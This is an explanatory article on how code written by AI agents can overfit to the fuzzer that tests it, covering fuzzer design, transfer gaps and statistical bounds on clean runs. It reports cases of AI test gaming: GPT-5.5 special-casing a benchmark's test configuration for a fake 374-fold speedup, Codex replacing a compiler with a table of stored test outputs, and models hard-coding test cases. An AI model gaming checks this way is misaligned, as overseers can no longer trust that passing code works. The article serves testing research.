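# Overfitting of agent-written code to the fuzzer that tests it

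## How does a fuzzer test code, and how does it steer an agent that writes code?

A fuzzer is software that tests a program by generating many inputs, running the program on each one, and checking for failures such as crashes. Security engineers have used fuzzers for decades on code that people wrote. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, but projects enrolled for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

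Developers now also run fuzzers on code written by AI agents, meaning language models that can edit files, run commands and read the results. The agent receives the fuzzer's findings and changes the code until there are no new findings. The faults may then be gone, or the code may handle the kind of input this fuzzer tends to produce and still fail on other inputs. In the second case, the code has overfitted to the fuzzer. The term comes from statistics, where a model can match the data it was built on and do badly on new data. The risk of overfitting depends a good deal on where the fuzzer's inputs come from.

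### The parts of a fuzzing setup

Some fuzzers, called mutators, alter stored example inputs (the seed corpus), while others, called generators, build each input from scratch. Either way, a small piece of code called the harness passes the input to the part of the program under test, and a rule called the oracle determines whether the run failed.

libFuzzer, which ships with the Clang compiler, shows how little this can take. Its harness is a single function that receives an array of bytes and does something with them. The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer* asks that this function tolerate any input (empty, huge or malformed), never exit, and be as deterministic as possible. The oracle is whatever counts as a failure: a crash, a run longer than 1,200 seconds, or more than 2,048 megabytes of memory, if the user keeps the default settings. Most users add a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler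 inserts and that report errors such as a read past the end of a buffer.

None of these rules detects a wrong answer that comes without a crash. Differential testing can catch such answers by running two programs on the same input and treating any difference in their outputs as a possible fault. Another way is to write checks specific to the problem. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed AI-written solutions to algorithmic puzzles with four oracles, which checked for timeouts, crashes, programs that give different outputs on the same input, and arithmetic overflow, where for instance a sum of large positive numbers comes out negative.

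### One cycle of a coverage-guided fuzzer

Most general-purpose mutators use coverage guidance, which means they record which branches of the program each input reaches. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) describes the cycle. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool, usually favouring inputs whose descendants have reached new code. It alters that input at random, by flipping bits, replacing bytes, or inserting and deleting blocks, then runs the program on the result and records the branches reached. If the new input reached a branch that nothing in the pool had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool for later mutation. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

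The libFuzzer manual has an example in which a function crashes only if its input begins with the three characters "HI!". A fuzzer that drew three random bytes each time would need about 16.8 million attempts on average to cause the crash. But the function checks one character at a time, so an input that begins with "H" reaches code that other inputs do not, and libFuzzer keeps that input and makes new ones from it. In the manual's sample run, which starts from an empty corpus, inputs number 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 each reach something new. The crash follows soon after input 1,832.

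This works much less well when the program expects highly structured input. A random change to the bytes of a C program nearly always yields a file that the compiler rejects, so the fuzzer tests little besides the error messages. The alternative is to build inputs from a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are well formed. The best-known tools enforce more than the grammar. Csmith, a fuzzer for C compilers, constructs random C programs so that they are valid and free of undefined behaviour (operations whose meaning the C standard doesn't define, so two correct compilers may treat them differently). Vikram notes that such generators use neither coverage guidance nor mutation.

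Vikram also had an AI agent write generators of this kind for seven Java libraries. Adding coverage guidance to them typically raised coverage by less than 3%, which was not statistically significant, whereas the gain was significant for every human-written generator in the comparison. A good enough generator may therefore not need coverage guidance, but what it can test depends on what its author thought to include.

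### What decides which inputs a program gets

Every fuzzer is more likely to produce some inputs than others. These likelihoods are its input distribution, which depends on ordinary choices such as its settings, seeds and harness.

Input length is one of them. Without a corpus or an explicit limit, libFuzzer produces nothing longer than 4,096 bytes, and it tries short inputs first. Ormandy (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, found a memory-corruption fault in the code that verifies digital signatures in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library, and wrote that the striking thing was "just how simple it is". A press report on his analysis, *mozilla properly fuzzed nss*, gives two reasons why extensive fuzzing had missed the fault. The fuzzers capped their inputs at 10,000 bytes although NSS had no such limit, and each harness tested one module separately, so nothing tested the library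 end to end. Running the fuzzers for longer would not have produced the inputs that this setup ruled out.

Seeds and dictionaries bias the fuzzer's inputs towards what somebody already had in mind. A dictionary is a list of keywords or special byte sequences that the fuzzer splices into its inputs, and it can greatly speed up the search for some input languages. Seeds have the same effect on a larger scale, since the fuzzer explores outwards from them. There is another problem when one agent writes both the program and its tests, including the seeds. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) points out that a model's code may look better on inputs from the same model than on inputs from a different one.

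The harness further narrows the range of inputs tested. In Yang and colleagues' setup, a language model reads the problem description, extracts bounds such as "n lies between 1 and 1,000,000", and writes a harness that stays within them and favours stressful cases, such as those that force the deepest recursion. This avoids wasting time on invalid inputs, but it also means that the fuzzer never tests what the program does when n is zero.

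Some generators never produce certain kinds of input at all. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a study of AI-written code for graphics processors, describes a task to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The benchmark's input generator produced only positive numbers. GPT-5.5 submitted code that checked whether the input matched the known test configuration and, if it did, returned the input unchanged. The benchmark credited this code with a 374-fold speedup, though a single negative number in the test data would have exposed the shortcut. The study calls the shortcut deliberate because the code contained a proper implementation for inputs of other shapes.

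Finally, a generator may rarely produce some of the inputs it is able to produce. Vikram counted how often one generator's saved test programs took each branch of a type check in a small compiler. Of the 822 programs that reached the check, 798 took one branch and 24 took the other, although the second branch controlled four times as much code.

### Regehr's case for fuzzers over test suites

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) argues that a fuzzer steers a coding agent better than an ordinary test suite does. Regehr is a compiler researcher who helped build the fuzzer Csmith, so he is not neutral, but his argument can be judged on its merits. An agent left free to do part of a job badly will sometimes do it badly, so he proposes removing that freedom with "executable oracles", his broad term for tools that automatically check some aspect of the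 work, from test suites to type systems. He considers test cases the weakest kind, even in large numbers, and a fuzzer stronger because it implicitly encodes a vast collection of them. His example is Claude's C Compiler, an AI-written compiler that passed a large standard test suite but still had 34 miscompilation bugs. He thinks it would not have had them if its developers had put Csmith and a similar tool, YARPGen, in the testing loop.

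That last claim is a prediction about a development process that did not take place, but the general point seems right. Regehr reports having seen models hard-code specific test cases into program logic, and memorised answers are of little use against a fuzzer that draws fresh inputs on every run. However, the argument does not show that the vast collection of tests is representative. It contains the tests that this generator is likely to produce, and the compiler's developers would have been tuning to those.

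Regehr also notes that an agent can satisfy almost any single check in a degenerate way. For example, a parser that rejects every file will never crash. He therefore favours combining checks that push the code in opposite directions. When he had OpenAI's Codex write analysis routines for a compiler, he gave it one tool that tested whether the results were sound and another that tested whether they were precise, and the agent produced better routines than any he had seen. He concedes that fuzzers are likely to miss some security defects, such as misuse of a cryptography library.

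### Three ways in which a fuzzer steers an agent

In the simplest arrangement, the fuzzer reports a crashing input, the agent reads the report and edits the code to fix the failure, and the fuzzer runs again. Regehr discusses JustHTML, a Python parser for web pages. Its developer had an agent build it against a large existing test suite and later added a fuzzer. AutoSafeCoder, a research system from 2024, similarly puts a fuzzer into the code-writing loop. This arrangement is probably the most common in everyday work, since it needs only an agent that can run a command, but there are no reliable counts.

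How much such a loop achieves depends heavily on the feedback. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave one coding model five rounds of repair under four kinds of security feedback and scored the results on a separate set of hidden tests. Their own system has a language model write attack scripts, runs them, and judges the recorded behaviour. Like a fuzzer, it reports failures from real executions, though it is not a fuzzer in the usual sense. With this system, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests for both function and security rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. When a language model judged the source code instead, the share of programs it called secure rose by 16 points, but the hidden score did not change. When a model wrote complete tests with expected outputs, that method's own measure rose by 11.8 points while the hidden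 score fell by 1.7. All four kinds of feedback showed improvement by their own measures, so those measures were weak evidence of real improvement.

A second arrangement drops the conversation and uses the fuzzer's crash as an acceptance test. The system stores a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers a known fault, and accepts a patch once that input no longer causes a failure. This is close to standard practice in automated vulnerability repair. *P2Patch* (2026) says earlier systems typically choose a target before patching begins, then check every attempt against the same alert, crash or PoC.

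Many add further conditions. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, a patch had to compile and stop every known PoC for the vulnerability. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), by one of the competing teams, the organisers pooled the valid PoCs from all teams to test patches, so a patch that blocked only its own team's crashing input could fail on another team's. *ContraFix* (2026) makes variants of the original PoC and requires the patch to stop those that cause the same crash and to pass the regression tests. If the patch fails, *ContraFix* carries it and its diagnostics into the next round as feedback.

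Human developers can make the same mistake. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a commit that a widely used dataset lists as the fix for a buffer overflow. The commit stopped the PoC from triggering the overflow by changing the fuzzer's input grammar, but it didn't fix the underlying fault.

The third arrangement is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. If the score came from a fuzzer, the fuzzer's results would affect all the code the model later writes. Very little published work does this with a conventional fuzzer. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. In the fuzzing papers, reinforcement learning trains the fuzzer; one system is rewarded for reaching rarely covered code and penalized for invalid inputs. Models that write code are mostly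 rewarded for code that compiles and passes unit tests, and those that repair vulnerabilities are rewarded for resemblance to a reference patch or scored by a learned judge. Similarly, *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a model to write input generators that distinguish between candidate solutions, but does not train the model that writes the solutions. A few projects, however, train test generators and code writers against each other.

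The clearest exceptions come from hardware design. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) trains a model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. It computes the reward by feeding random inputs to the model's circuit and a trusted reference circuit, then comparing the outputs. For circuits without memory, it uses 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs each. This amounts to differential testing with a random generator and no coverage guidance. The comparison is possible because every training problem comes with a correct answer, which new software does not have. *VeriReason* (2025) does something similar with at least 100 test inputs per task, some random within constraints. It uses the same test programs to compute the reward and to validate the finished model's output, so its validation cannot distinguish a correct circuit from one that only passes those tests.

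For ordinary software, the nearest thing to a fuzzing reward is again the one used by Le and colleagues. They trained two small models with a reward that was half unit tests and half security. The security half was zero if any attack script produced a recorded violation and full marks otherwise, even if no script had yielded usable evidence. The larger model reached 68.7% on the hidden tests, against 57.1% with a reward from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, and 54.5% with a learned scorer. With the smaller model, the rewards from the static analyser and the learned scorer kept rising while the hidden scores declined. The execution-based reward held up better, but Le and colleagues computed their attack scripts in advance and reused them throughout training, and they warn that this may lead models to specialize to those scripts.

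## What does it mean for code to overfit to a fuzzer?

Code has overfitted to a fuzzer when changes to the code have made it fail less often on that fuzzer's inputs but not on other inputs. Checking for this requires defining a failure rate and measuring it before and after the changes.

### Failure rates and the transfer gap

Let c be a program and D an input distribution. The failure rate f(c, D) is the probability that an input drawn from D makes c fail, as judged by the oracle. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, call the inputs on which c fails the failure set. With a given oracle, the failure set depends only on the program, while the failure rate also depends on D. A single crashing input therefore proves that the failure set is not empty, but it can't be used to determine the rate. Their example is a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or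 more, which make up about 0.57% of its traffic. A tester who drew inputs evenly from 0 to 99 would pick one of 50 or more half the time.

Reliability engineers usually take D to be the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions in actual use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) concludes that reliability depends on both the software and how people use it. A fuzzer's distribution is deliberately different from the operational profile. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. So a program's failure rate under a fuzzer does not estimate how often users will see it fail. Even the failure rate for users would not be enough to assess security, because an attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random.

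The transfer gap is the failure rate on the held-out fuzzer's inputs minus the failure rate on the development fuzzer's inputs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, uses the same quantity for ordinary tests, calculated as the pass rate on tests the agent can see minus the pass rate on hidden tests.

The held-out fuzzer can be the same tool with a higher length limit or another corpus. Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, ran four fuzzers on one program and changed only which fuzzer had produced the starting seeds. In the ranking by code coverage, AFL++ fell from first to third and libFuzzer rose from last to second.

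Coverage-guided fuzzers complicate the definition because an edit to the code can change which inputs the fuzzer tries, as well as which inputs cause failures. One way around this is to save a sample of inputs and run the code on it before and after the edit.

### A parser with one fault

A parser might read records that begin with a two-byte length, from 0 to 65,535, followed by that many bytes of data. It rejects any record whose stated length exceeds the data supplied. It then copies the data one byte at a time, counting the bytes with a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot go above 32,767. When a record holds 32,768 bytes of data, the counter wraps round to −32,768 after the last byte, the loop continues, and the parser writes to memory in front of its buffer. Every valid record with 32,768 or more bytes of data fails this way.

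Suppose the development fuzzer produces inputs of at most 4,096 bytes, which is libFuzzer's default limit. The longest valid record it can produce has 4,094 bytes of data. The fuzzer can put a larger number in the length field, but the parser then rejects the record before copying anything. The failure rate on the fuzzer's inputs is therefore exactly zero, however long it runs. A confidence bound computed from the clean run would not reveal the fault, because it covers only the distribution that the tester sampled.

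Now suppose the held-out fuzzer draws valid lengths evenly from 0 to 65,535 and supplies the matching amount of data. Of the 65,536 possible lengths, 32,768 trigger the fault, so the failure rate and the transfer gap are both 50%.

### Three kinds of code that pass one fuzzer

This parser is correct only on the kinds of input the development fuzzer generates. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if an agent fixes every crash it receives but none comes from a long record, the parser will still mishandle long records, whether or not the agent knows about the fuzzer's length limit.

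Zhao and colleagues found failures like this far more often than deliberate cheating. When asked to build an SQL database, agents often wrote separate code for each query feature. This code passed the visible tests, which exercised one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined features in a single query, and these queries failed because the pieces of code did not share information such as which columns a join had introduced. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

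The overflow in Mozilla's NSS library is a close real counterpart. Ormandy notes that a few kilobytes of junk could trigger it. That would have fitted under the 10,000-byte cap on fuzzed inputs, so the harnesses were probably the bigger obstacle to finding the bug. Some of them tested certificate verification with hard-coded certificates, so they could never supply an oversized signature. The project's combined coverage figures still showed the vulnerable code as extensively fuzzed.

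A memorising parser might instead hold a table of the 200 records in the seed corpus, with the right output for each, and return an empty record for any other input. If testing only replays the seed corpus and compares the outputs with a trusted parser's, the failure rate is zero. Once the fuzzer starts to alter the seeds, nearly every valid input is missing from the table, so the comparison fails. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss these wrong outputs.

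Zhao and colleagues report a much larger program of the same kind. They asked OpenAI's Codex to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure that managed the agent kept the table because it ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests.

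The last kind is code whose behaviour depends on being fuzzed. Suppose the developers set a flag when they build the parser for fuzzing, and the parser rejects all records of 32,768 bytes or more when the flag is on. Neither fuzzer now triggers a crash, so the transfer gap is zero, yet the version that users run would still fail on half of the held-out fuzzer's records. Changing the fuzzer doesn't help while both fuzzers test the same build. To expose the difference, the tester has to run the same inputs on both builds. Such code can have a legitimate purpose. Mozilla's *Fuzzing NSS* documents a build mode called "Totally Lacking Security", which replaces various cryptographic checks with dummies because the real checks get in the way of fuzzing.

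An agent is unlikely to write a table of known answers or a branch on a fuzzing flag by accident, though the branch alone is weak evidence of motive. It can, however, unintentionally write code that is correct only where the fuzzer tests it. Researchers disagree about what to call these cases. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, although they concede that the SQL failure was not deliberate. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, counts only solutions that copy specific values from the visible tests or return hard-coded answers designed to pass them. It explicitly excludes solutions that merely pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. The narrower definition seems better suited to fuzzing, because a transfer gap is a fact about the program, and a claim about intent needs further evidence from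 the code itself or from a record of the agent's work.

### Measuring before and after the repairs

Measuring the gap once is not enough to distinguish overfitting from a lack of testing. Research on automated program repair has mostly not needed the distinction. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, pointed out that judging patches on the tests used to make them cannot separate correct patches from overfitted ones. As *ComPass* (2026) sets out, a patch is usually said to overfit if it passes the available tests but is not equivalent to the fix that the developer intended. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, similarly count patches that pass the observed tests and fail hidden ones. This definition works well for a patch aimed at one known fault, but it is too broad for a whole program, because most large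 programs that pass their tests still contain faults, many of which have nothing to do with the tests.

Claude's C Compiler, for example, passed 97.8% of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3% of their hidden ones, although its developers had used neither set. Almost all of the difference came from invalid C programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. The test suite its developers did use contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking, but they did not measure the compiler at an earlier stage of development. They would have got the same figures from a compiler that had never rejected invalid programs, even if developing it against the test suite had done no harm.

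Overfitting can be detected by measuring the code's failure rates on the development fuzzer and on held-out tests, both before and after the repair loop. If the development rate falls while the held-out rate stays flat or rises, the code has overfitted. If both fall, the repairs generalized, even if the held-out rate remains high.

To see this in the parser, give the first draft a second fault. It computes a checksum two bytes at a time, and so reads past the end of any record with an odd length. Suppose also that the development fuzzer draws valid lengths evenly from 0 to 4,094. Three possible repairs all satisfy it:

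| Version of the parser | Failure rate, development fuzzer | Failure rate, held-out fuzzer | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Checksum handles every odd length | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Checksum handles odd lengths below 4,096 only | 0% | 72% | 72 points |
| Checksum copies the record and a zero byte into a 4,096-byte buffer | 0% | 94% | 94 points |

The repair that handles every odd length is sound, and it lowers the held-out failure rate from 75% to 50%. But the transfer gap doubles, because the repair removes every failure that the development fuzzer could find and leaves the failures on long records unfixed. A growing gap is therefore not enough to show overfitting, which should be judged by whether the held-out failure rate improves.

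The repair limited to short records barely changes the held-out rate. The fixed buffer raises it, because every record of 4,096 bytes or more now overflows the buffer, including many that the draft handled correctly. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) calls the first outcome incomplete fixing and the second regression introduction. It finds that automatically generated tests help mainly against regressions, because the generator has no independent source of correct outputs for inputs that the old program got wrong.

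A fuzzer is less restricted in this respect because a crash is a failure whatever the correct output would have been. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) takes advantage of this by alternating between searching for patches and searching for inputs that make the patched programs crash or hang. That should remove some overfitted patches. However, the fuzzer is then a development fuzzer because it helps choose the patch, so assessing the final patch requires a different fuzzer.

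At least one real case has figures from before and after the repairs. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, started from a report that Claude's C Compiler had miscompiled 5 of 101 programs generated by YARPGen and 14 of 101 generated by Csmith. He had Codex repair 11 bugs he found with YARPGen. Overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each fuzzer then produced no miscompilations. Csmith was not used in the repairs, so by this criterion the repairs transferred to it.

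In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues append to *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The study counted 73.8% of their optimisations as reward hacking because the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training of a full model. This figure concerns speed, not failures, and it may overstate the problem, since a real improvement to one small component can be too small to show up in a full training run.

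### When the second fuzzer's inputs are harder

A gap in failure rates between two fuzzers is not enough to show overfitting, as Regehr's starting figures illustrate. Csmith's programs broke the compiler 9 percentage points more often than YARPGen's before he had made any repairs with either fuzzer, so his repair loop could not have caused the difference. Csmith's programs may have been harder for this compiler, or 101 programs from each fuzzer may have been too few to tell.

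Machine-learning researchers faced the same question about image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks that the field had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, but accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on one benchmark and by 11% to 14% on the other. They divided the drop in accuracy into three parts: adaptation to the particular test examples, a difference between the old and new distributions, and chance. The larger new test set had 10,000 images, so chance could account for only about one percentage point of its drop.

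To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared earlier models with later ones. Later models had presumably undergone more tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have left them with smaller gains on the new images than on the old ones. Each additional point of accuracy on the old sets came with 1.1 points on one new set and 1.7 on the other. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by selecting only the easiest new images.

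Running the development fuzzer again with new random numbers tests whether the code has adapted to particular inputs. This would expose the memorising parser but not the signed counter, because the new inputs would be as short as the old ones.

Comparing two different fuzzers requires more care. A reference program, which testers trust to be correct, can identify failures that no correct program could avoid. Suppose one in ten of the held-out fuzzer's records states a length greater than the data supplied, and the oracle wrongly treats every rejection as a failure. A correct parser would then fail 10% of the time, and those records should not count against the agent's parser. Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program for every task that passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so impossible tests cannot explain their gaps. But a perfect score from the reference program does not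 show that the two sets are equally hard for imperfect code, since a correct parser handles short and long records equally well and an imperfect one might not.

Comparing the code with an earlier version by the same agent corrects for that difference in difficulty. In the table, the held-out rate after a repair should be compared with the draft's 75%, not with the development fuzzer's 0%. The comparison is informative only if the earlier version works reasonably well, because a draft that fails on every input can hardly get worse. Zhao and colleagues report C compilers with a gap of zero that did not work at all. If the agent had the fuzzer from the start, there may be no version from before fuzzing began. In that case, the same agent could write the program again without the fuzzer's findings, preferably several times, because two attempts can differ for reasons unrelated to fuzzing.

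## What does a long run without failures prove?

When a fuzzer finds plenty of failures, a tester can estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of inputs. By the end of a repair loop, the fuzzer usually finds no more failures, so this estimate is zero. That is too optimistic, because a few more inputs might have caused a failure. A clean run still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit depends on how the fuzzer drew its inputs and how the tester chose the code.

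### The rule of three

If a program fails on one input in 1,000, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent inputs is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if a tester sees no failures in 3,000 such inputs, either the program fails less often than one input in 1,000, or the tester saw a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening.

If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) for small p. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = (ln 20)/n ≈ 2.996/n. So if n independent inputs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 200,000 inputs without a failure, the limit is 0.0015%, or about one failure in 67,000 inputs.

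Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use the exact version for AI-written code. They calculate how many comparisons without a disagreement it takes to conclude that a model's independent solutions to one task rarely disagree. Ruling out a disagreement rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 such comparisons by their formula and 300 by the rule of three.

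The 95% means that, in a run planned in advance, a program whose failure rate is above the limit will pass at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this program's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how good the program was likely to be before the run. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every failure rate was equally likely at the start. After n inputs without a failure, it puts the chance that the next input fails at 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.0005% for 200,000 inputs.

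The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. A generator that builds each test from a new random number meets both conditions as long as nobody changes the program or the settings during the run. Regehr's overnight runs on the repaired C compiler nearly meet them.

It used to be hard to test a program on large numbers of inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) cites a conjecture that Hamlet and Voas made about 25 years earlier, that reliability beyond 100 million executions without a failure would probably never be testable. By 2018, OSS-Fuzz was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day.

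But the limit covers only inputs that the fuzzer can produce, no matter how many it runs. Böhme states that his statistical claims hold only over the fuzzer's search space, and compares a fuzzer to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. The record parser with the 16-bit counter, for instance, would pass tests on any number of short records. The limit also covers only failures that the oracle detects.

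### From the fuzzer's inputs to real ones

To say anything about users, the tester has to relate the fuzzer's distribution D to the distribution of real inputs, U. Suppose that U is at most M times as likely as D to produce any given input that the fuzzer can produce. The failures that users meet then fall into two groups:

- Some come from inputs that the fuzzer can produce. Each such input is at most M times as likely in real use, so together they contribute at most M times the fuzzer's failure rate.
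- The rest come from inputs that the fuzzer can never produce. In the worst case all of these fail, so they contribute at most their whole share of real use.

Adding the two gives the transfer bound:

failure rate in use ≤ M × failure rate under the fuzzer + share of real inputs the fuzzer can never produce

With M = 1,000 and 200,000 clean inputs, the first term is 1,000 × 0.0015%, or 1.5%. If 2% of real records are longer than the fuzzer's length limit, the bound is 3.5%. Running the fuzzer for longer reduces the 1.5% but not the 2%.

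The failure rate in use could plausibly be 1,000 times the rate under the fuzzer. Suppose 1% of real records use an old compression option, the fuzzer sets that option in one input out of 100,000, and the parser fails whenever it is set. The failure rate is then 0.001% under the fuzzer and 1% in use. A run of 200,000 inputs has about a 14% chance of never setting the option and so showing no failures.

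M can also be so large that the bound is useless. If every valid file must begin with a particular four-byte signature and the fuzzer fills those bytes at random, only one input in 4.3 billion gets past the check. M is then at least 4.3 billion, and the tester would need about 13 billion clean inputs to bring the bound below 100%. Seeds that already contain the signature largely solve this problem, which is a good reason to use them despite the bias they introduce.

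In practice, choosing a value for M is mostly a matter of judgement. A tester can compare how often a feature appears in recorded real inputs and in the fuzzer's inputs, but this gives only a lower bound on M. In Vikram's small compiler, for example, about 3% of the generated programs that reached a type check took its second branch. If half of real programs take that branch, M is at least about 17. Another feature that nobody thought to count might make M much larger.

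The bound describes the worst case, in which the remaining failures occur on the inputs the fuzzer is least likely to generate. This is somewhat unlikely for code written without the fuzzer, but much more plausible after a repair loop, because the loop removes the failures the fuzzer finds often and leaves those it finds rarely or never. The fuzzer's failure rate is therefore a worse guide to real use after repairs than before.

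Attackers need separate treatment because they choose their inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines residual risk in terms of an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer, but finds a vulnerability that the security assessor missed. If inputs are independent, the fuzzers are identical, and the assessor's run is clean with probability q, then an equally long run by the attacker finds a vulnerability with probability 1 − q. The chance that both happen is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%, however faulty the program is. This maximum falls to 3.5% if the assessor runs ten times as many inputs as the attacker, and rises to 72% if the attacker runs ten times as many as the assessor. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker with a different fuzzer.

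### Stored inputs and many candidates

Running new inputs after every edit takes time, so a developer may prefer to save a few hundred and reuse them. Reusing them weakens the evidence, because an agent that tries many programs on the same inputs has many chances to find one that passes by luck.

Suppose a tester draws m inputs once and stores them. An agent writes k candidate programs without seeing these inputs, and the tester keeps one that passes them all. A candidate with failure rate p passes with probability at most e^(−pm). The chance that at least one of k such candidates passes is at most the sum of their separate chances, k × e^(−pm). Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the selection bound:

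p = (ln k + ln 20)/m

For a single candidate fixed in advance, ln k is zero and the formula reduces to the rule of three, which gives a limit of 0.6% when m = 500. At the same m, the limit grows slowly with k, to about 2% for 1,000 candidates and about 3.4% for a million.

The limit is worse if the agent sees the failing inputs, as it does in most repair loops, because the final program then depends on which stored inputs the agent received. After ten reports there are about 500^10 possible sequences of inputs, each of which could have led to a different program, and only the other 490 inputs still work as a test. The same argument then gives a limit of about 13%. Once the agent has seen all 500 inputs and their correct outputs, a clean result proves nothing about other inputs, because a program that only looked up the 500 stored answers would pass.

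Fresh random inputs remove the loss if the fuzzer draws them after the tester chooses the program. If the chosen program passes 500 fresh inputs, the limit is 0.6% again, no matter how many candidates the agent discarded or what it saw while writing them. However, fresh inputs from the same fuzzer come from the same distribution, so they don't change M or the share of inputs that the fuzzer cannot produce.

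### Stopping at the first clean night

A common routine is to fuzz overnight, have the agent fix any failures, and stop after the first night without one. Each night's inputs are new, but the tester is still selecting for a version that passes, because the routine continues until one does.

Suppose the agent's edits leave the failure rate unchanged at 0.0015%. A night of 200,000 independent inputs then has a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it has no failures. Over 30 nights, the chance of at least one clean night is 79%. The correction is the same as for stored inputs, but uses the number of nights instead of the number of candidates. For up to 30 nights, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 6.4/n, or 0.0032% for 200,000 inputs. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty about M.

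Adding up the inputs from all the nights is a bigger mistake. If the agent edited the code after each failing night, only the last 200,000 inputs tested the final version, so the six million inputs from thirty nights don't support a limit of 0.00005%. A better routine is to freeze the code after the first clean night, run the fuzzer once more, and base the limit on that run alone. If that run finds a failure and the agent repairs the code, the tester should count the next confirmation run as another attempt.

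Small timing differences can also affect what a coverage-guided fuzzer tests. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues explain in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* that fuzzers derived from AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, often prioritize inputs that run quickly. Tiny differences in timing can therefore change which inputs the fuzzer alters, and the effects grow as the run goes on, even with a fixed random seed. Two overnight runs with the same fuzzer, program and settings can explore noticeably different inputs, so a run without failures may be partly luck.

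### Good-Turing: the chance of seeing something new

The rule of three uses only the number of inputs and the absence of failures. Böhme adapted a method from ecology to also use the coverage that a fuzzer records. He treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the program as a species. When many species in a survey have been caught only once, ecologists expect that many more remain undiscovered.

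The Good-Turing estimator estimates the probability that the next input will follow a new path. It divides the number of singletons, which are paths that exactly one input has followed, by n, the number of inputs so far. To see why, we can imagine removing one input from the record. Its path would be new to the remaining inputs exactly when that path is a singleton, and the share of inputs for which this is true is the number of singletons divided by n. According to Böhme, Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War, while working on the Enigma codes.

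Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, for a week:

| Time | Inputs | Singletons | Estimated chance that the next input is new | Expected wait for a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | about 1.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | about 15 minutes |

AFL's display shows the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second. A tester relying on that figure would have thought the run was becoming more productive when it had almost stopped finding anything new. AFL found no crashes all week.

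The estimate is relevant to faults because, if nothing has crashed so far, a crash would be new behaviour. The chance that the next input crashes therefore cannot exceed the chance that it shows new behaviour of some kind. Böhme calls this upper limit the residual risk, and argues that estimates using the paths are more accurate than those from older methods, which use only the number of clean inputs.

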